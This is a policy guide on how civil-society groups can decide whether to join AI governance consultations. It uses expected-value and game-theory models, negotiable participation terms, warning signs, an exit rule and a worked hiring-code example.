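Groups often accept an invitation to join without comparing it with their alternatives. Van Huijstee (2012), in *Multi-stakeholder initiatives*, a guide for civil-society groups from the Dutch research organisation SOMO, warns that groups "jump on" joint schemes because meeting with all the major companies looks like a chance to influence them. Van Huijstee advises first weighing the costs, benefits and risks against those of other strategies. This advice is based on research and interviews about supply-chain schemes, not on a test of whether groups that follow it do better.

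### A rough model

A simple formula shows what the comparison involves. A group should join if:

(p_in − p_out) × V > q × H + C

- p_in is the chance of winning its main demand if it joins, and p_out is the chance if it stays outside.
- V is the value of that demand.
- q is the chance that the group's presence gets people to accept a bad outcome they would otherwise have resisted.
- H is the harm that outcome would do.
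- C is the extra cost of taking part, mostly staff time.

The model is only illustrative. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the group has to invent a scale for comparing V, H and C.

Suppose a group values its demand at 100 points and thinks it has a 0.30 chance of winning it from inside and a 0.20 chance from outside. Joining then adds 10 points of expected value. With H at 100 and C at 3, the expected loss from joining is 8 points if the risk q is 0.05, so the group should join. If q is 0.10, the expected loss is 13 points and it should refuse. The decision changes at a q of 0.07, and few people could confidently tell a risk of 0.05 from a risk of 0.10.

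q is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what other people would have done if the group had stayed away. A group can estimate p_in and p_out roughly from what similar groups have won inside and outside comparable processes. But it can't observe how members of parliament would have voted on a text without the group's name attached. Survey experiments on climate delegations give conflicting estimates of how much civil society's presence raises approval, and they tested the public, not legislators. A group will probably do better to work out the value of q at which its decision would change, and then ask whether the host would struggle to get the plan accepted without the group.

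A group can easily overestimate its chance of winning from inside. Van Huijstee finds that insiders tend to judge a scheme's results more favourably than outsiders do, so someone who won't attend the meetings should make the estimate. The estimate should also account for the campaigning the group would give up by joining.

How much a seat helps also depends on the stage of the decision. Renaissance Numérique divides decision-making into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, formal approval, implementation and review. Participants in its discussions thought civil society generally had the most ways to act at the beginning and end, and the fewest at formal approval. If so, a seat may add little when the agenda is debated openly, because a group can influence that debate through the press. It may add much more when experts set the agenda or draft the text behind closed doors.

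When a group weighs the harm that joining could do, it should include damage to its own reputation. In 2011, a German television documentary accused the conservation organisation WWF of legitimising destructive farming by joining roundtables on soy and palm oil. WWF denied most of the accusations and argued that a few companies controlled these industries, so working with them protected more wildlife than refusing to take part. Even if WWF was right, a smaller organisation might not have survived the same publicity.

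### How two groups can trap each other

The formula assumes the group decides alone, but a host often invites several groups. Suppose the host needs approval from at least one of two respected groups. The numbers below show what each group gains.

| | B refuses | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A joins | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both groups refuse to join, the host has to improve its plan, which is worth 3 to each group. If only one joins, it wins a concession worth 4 for its own members, and the other gets nothing. If both join, the host can use both groups' names and has little reason to concede much to either.

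Whatever B does, group A does better by joining, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B refuses and 1 rather than 0 if B joins. B can reason the same way, so both join and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These payoffs are unrealistic if the host can manage without either group. The Canadian government finished its AI consultation on schedule even though 41 organisations refused to take part. If a joint refusal is worth only 0.5 to each group, they are better off joining together. Joining together may also be worth more than 1, because allies can support each other's demands during drafting. Those who signed the joint letter on the Code got part of the discrimination clause back.

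A group that stays outside can still achieve something. In the Dutch Soy Coalition, some members worked with companies inside the soy roundtable while others publicly criticised it, partly because it allowed genetically modified soy. Van Huijstee reports that they disagreed about tactics but recognised that both sides had a role. When two groups want the same result, it may be best for one to join and the other to keep up the pressure from outside.

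If the payoffs in the table are right, a joint pledge to refuse can help, but only if there is a penalty for breaking it. Without one, a group that trusts the other to refuse still gets 4 by breaking the pledge and only 3 by keeping it. Suppose a group that breaks the pledge loses 2 points because its members and allies trust it less. Joining alone is then worth 2, less than the 3 from refusing together, and joining alongside the other group is worth −1, less than the 0 from refusing while the other joins. Both groups should then refuse. Groups that expect to work together for years may already face a penalty of this size.

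A conditional pledge is usually more useful than a boycott, because the host can satisfy it. Two groups promise to stay out unless the host gives each of them the same written terms. The pledge fails if a third respected group is willing to join without those terms. Van Huijstee points out that companies can often turn to another organisation when one is too confrontational, whereas an employer in a pay negotiation has to reach agreement with the union. Large coalitions may also struggle to agree on their conditions, but they can at least agree that members who join won't tell the others to keep quiet.

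### Which terms should a group ask for?

Groups have had little say over the terms of their participation. Hickok and colleagues write that the contours of civil society's inclusion at the New Delhi summit "weren't negotiated; they were granted." But better terms can make a bad offer worth accepting. Access to the drafters raises p_in, freedom to object lowers q, and payment lowers C.

Two sets of published proposals cover many of these terms. The Global Network Initiative wrote the brief *From Delhi to Geneva* with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi after the 2026 summit. NETmundial's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, from a 2024 meeting on internet governance, contain 13 guidelines and 12 steps for running digital policy processes.

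| Term | What it prevents | Closest that an AI process has come |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to drafters | Companies answering their critics in private | Equal rights for experts in the European standards working groups, which now mostly comment |
| Published minutes | Decisions based on arguments that nobody could rebut | Working-group minutes for the EU code on AI-generated content |
| Written reasons for rejected advice | The host ignoring advice without having to explain | Explanatory boxes in the Code's second draft |
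| Freedom to dissent in public | Silence that looks like consent | Axon's first board, which published its own reports |
| Paid time | Only well-funded groups taking part | Apparently none of the summits or EU codes |
| Control over use of the group's name | The host presenting attendance as approval | Apparently none |

#### Access, minutes and reasons

NETmundial recommends that everyone take part "on equal footing", while the Global Network Initiative wants working groups or steering committees that help set the agenda and shape the final text. Equal footing is hard to define when a company can send twenty lawyers, so a group should ask for terms it can count, such as the same number of hours with the drafters as companies get, at the same stage. It should also ask for dates. When the Code's third draft came out, the European Commission said it would offer workshops to model providers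 and member states, but said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society.

Minutes are the easiest of these terms to get, since a host has already published some. The European Commission published the minutes of the first working-group meetings and a list of participants for its code on labelling AI-generated content. Participants in the earlier Code had no such list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, they also never saw the minutes of the provider workshops, even though the Commission promised them again with the second draft. A group should therefore ask for a deadline for publishing minutes that falls before the next round of comments.

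NETmundial also calls on organisers to report how they considered people's input and why. The Global Network Initiative asks for a public repository of submissions and summaries of how they affected the result. But a summary can leave out an awkward demand. A stronger term would require the host to answer each organisation's main requests in writing. The host could reasonably limit these to three per organisation, because answering every comment from hundreds of participants would take months.

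#### Freedom to object

Misunderstandings about public criticism are common even when everyone acts in good faith. Van Huijstee reports that companies often expect discretion from their partners, while campaign groups assume they can still say anything.

This caused a serious conflict at the Fair Wear Foundation, a Dutch scheme for better conditions in clothing factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which sat on its board alongside business associations, publicly called for action over a supplier. One of the companies affected belonged to an association on the board but not to the scheme. That company challenged its association's involvement, and some board members questioned whether they should stay.

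The board then agreed that the campaign would first let the association contact its member, and could go public if that didn't work. But the members still disagreed about when the association's attempt had failed. An AI group could avoid this problem by agreeing to a fixed notice period, such as ten working days, after which it may publish without permission. It should also list in advance which documents are confidential, so that the host can't later call embarrassing ones confidential.

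Hosts of AI governance processes have tolerated a good deal of dissent. The signatories of the joint letter attacked the Code's third draft while still taking part. But they included well-known organisations acting together, and a small group that depends on the host for future invitations may need written protection for dissent.

#### Money and names

The Global Network Initiative wants support with travel and visas, and suggests holding consultations at conferences that groups already attend, which would save money. NETmundial asks more generally for resources and skills. Neither asks hosts to pay for people's working time, so their proposals would not cover most of the work, which includes reading drafts, consulting members and reporting back.

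Payment can also make a group less willing to criticise the host. SAVE, an Indian organisation that defends garment workers, limits this risk in its work for the Fair Wear Foundation, which pays it to interview workers outside their factories. SAVE has no contact with factory managers. A group on an AI body could ask for a fixed sum from an independent fund, payable even if the group objects to the result or leaves.

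Both proposals also fail to give a group control over how its name is used, which is a serious gap. Alongside the Code's third draft, the Commission wrote that each draft "reflects the views of stakeholders" in the working groups and provider workshops. Some of those stakeholders soon wrote to the commissioner in charge to condemn the draft. A host should agree to state, wherever it lists participants, that taking part doesn't imply approval, and to link to any objections. This would take almost no effort, so a refusal would suggest that the host wants to use the names as endorsements.

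The Geneva summit is a good time to ask for such terms. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss government official, has praised the São Paulo guidelines for addressing power differences and encouraging more than superficial participation, according to Digital Watch. Groups can ask Switzerland to follow them. They could also ask it to confirm speakers properly and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, as five coalitions requested in the Global Network Initiative's review of the UN Dialogue.

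### What to record from the first day

Gradual changes are hard to notice without a starting point. Before the first meeting, a group should write down its demands, collect its public statements from the past year, and estimate how much staff time it spends on outside campaigning. Someone who doesn't attend the meetings should keep this record up to date. Van Huijstee likewise recommends involving at least two people and having the representative report back regularly, because a negotiator has to reach agreement with their own organisation as well as with the other side.

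The record should include any of these warning signs:

- The host made the main decision before it sent the invitation, or can't say what evidence would make it drop the plan.
- Promised minutes and replies arrive after the deadline for comments, or never.
- Other participants refer to papers or meetings that the group didn't know about.
- The host uses the group's name without mentioning its objections, as OpenAI did with its well-being council.
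- The group's public statements become vaguer, or it starts criticising groups outside more than the host.
- Officials or companies cite the process as a reason to delay a law.
- Companies withdraw from their commitments or fail to report on them. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) lists both among the problems that have limited the EU's codes for online platforms.

A group considering whether to advise a company should also ask who wants the advice and why. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners, in which companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers or compliance. Most respondents came from a paid survey site, so they may not represent the industry. Still, a product team that wants to know what customers will buy may have no authority to consider whether the product should exist.

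Any one of these signs may mean little. Minutes may be late because an official is overworked, and a group may have gone quiet because its press officer left. The group should worry more if the same problem continues after it has complained, or if several problems appear together.

### An exit rule

Even large organisations can neglect to plan their departure. USAID (2022), the US government's foreign aid agency, reviewed 17 joint initiatives with at least one commercial partner and found that one of the main problems was not knowing enough about how and when to leave. Without a plan, people may stay because each draft is only slightly worse than the last and they have already spent months on the work. Van Huijstee advises groups to decide in advance what would count as success as well as failure, since there is no reason to keep participating once it has served its purpose.

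A good rule for leaving needs a date, a test that others can check, and a decision-maker other than the person who attends the meetings. The date should fall while the host can still change the text. Reporters Without Borders left the Code process after the last written comments, when it had little left to bargain with.

If the test is met, the group should probably leave by default, but its board should be able to vote to stay, because an automatic exit could come at a bad moment. In July 2025, for example, those still taking part learned of late deletions from the Code and protested before the Commission published it. A group can also leave in stages, for instance by withdrawing its name while continuing to send comments.

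The rule also affects the decision to join. In the earlier example, the group should refuse if q is 0.10. But if it expects to recognise half of the bad outcomes and leave publicly before people accept them, q falls to 0.05 and the group should join. The calculation assumes that the people whose approval matters will hear about the departure, which they won't if the group resigns in a private email.

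Telling the host about the rule gives it a reason to cooperate. Publishing the rule makes the threat more credible, but could also make a sensible compromise look like a retreat.

### An invitation to a hiring code

Suppose a labour ministry wants a voluntary code for software that screens job applicants. It offers a nine-month place in the drafting group to a disability rights network with six staff. The drafters would meet with software companies every month but with the network only twice. The network's main demand is that rejected applicants can have a person review the decision. Meanwhile, parliament is considering a bill that would regulate the same software.

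The network values its demand at 100 points. It estimates its chance of success at 0.25 inside and 0.15 outside, so joining adds 10 points. It sets H at 120 because the code could replace the bill, which covers much more than human review. With q at 0.10 and a staff cost of 4, joining also subtracts 16 points (0.10 × 120 + 4), more than the 10 it adds, so the network should refuse the offer as it stands.

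It then estimates the effect of better terms. Equal access to the drafters would raise its chance inside to 0.30, freedom to dissent and control over its name would reduce q to 0.05, and payment would halve the staff cost.

| Terms granted | Gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | Refuse |
| Payment only | 10 | 14 | Refuse |
| Equal access only | 15 | 16 | Refuse, narrowly |
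| Dissent and control over its name only | 10 | 10 | Evenly balanced |
| Equal access, dissent and control over its name | 15 | 10 | Join |
| All of them | 15 | 8 | Join |

These are guesses, but the network can see from them that it can give up payment more safely than the other terms. The ministry has also invited a jobseekers' union and promised parliament to involve at least one organisation of affected people. The network and the union agree that neither will join unless both get equal access, freedom to dissent and control over their names. The ministry accepts these terms but refuses to pay, and both groups join.

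The network's board decides that the network will leave if the second draft, due in month five, contains no right to human review and the drafters have given no written reason. The network will also leave if the ministry uses its name to argue against the bill. In either case, the board can vote to stay.

Under the draft in month five, employers only have to "consider" human review. The drafters explain in writing that small firms couldn't afford more. The network disagrees, but the drafters have given a reason, so it stays in the process and proposes an exemption for firms with fewer than 20 employees.

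Two weeks later, the minister tells parliament that the bill is unnecessary because disability organisations are helping to write the code. The network asks for a correction and doesn't get one within five days. Its board narrowly votes to leave, and the network publishes its objections and its record of the process while a committee is still examining the bill. The union stays, since its agreement with the network covered only the terms for joining, and raises the small-firm exemption with the drafters on its own.
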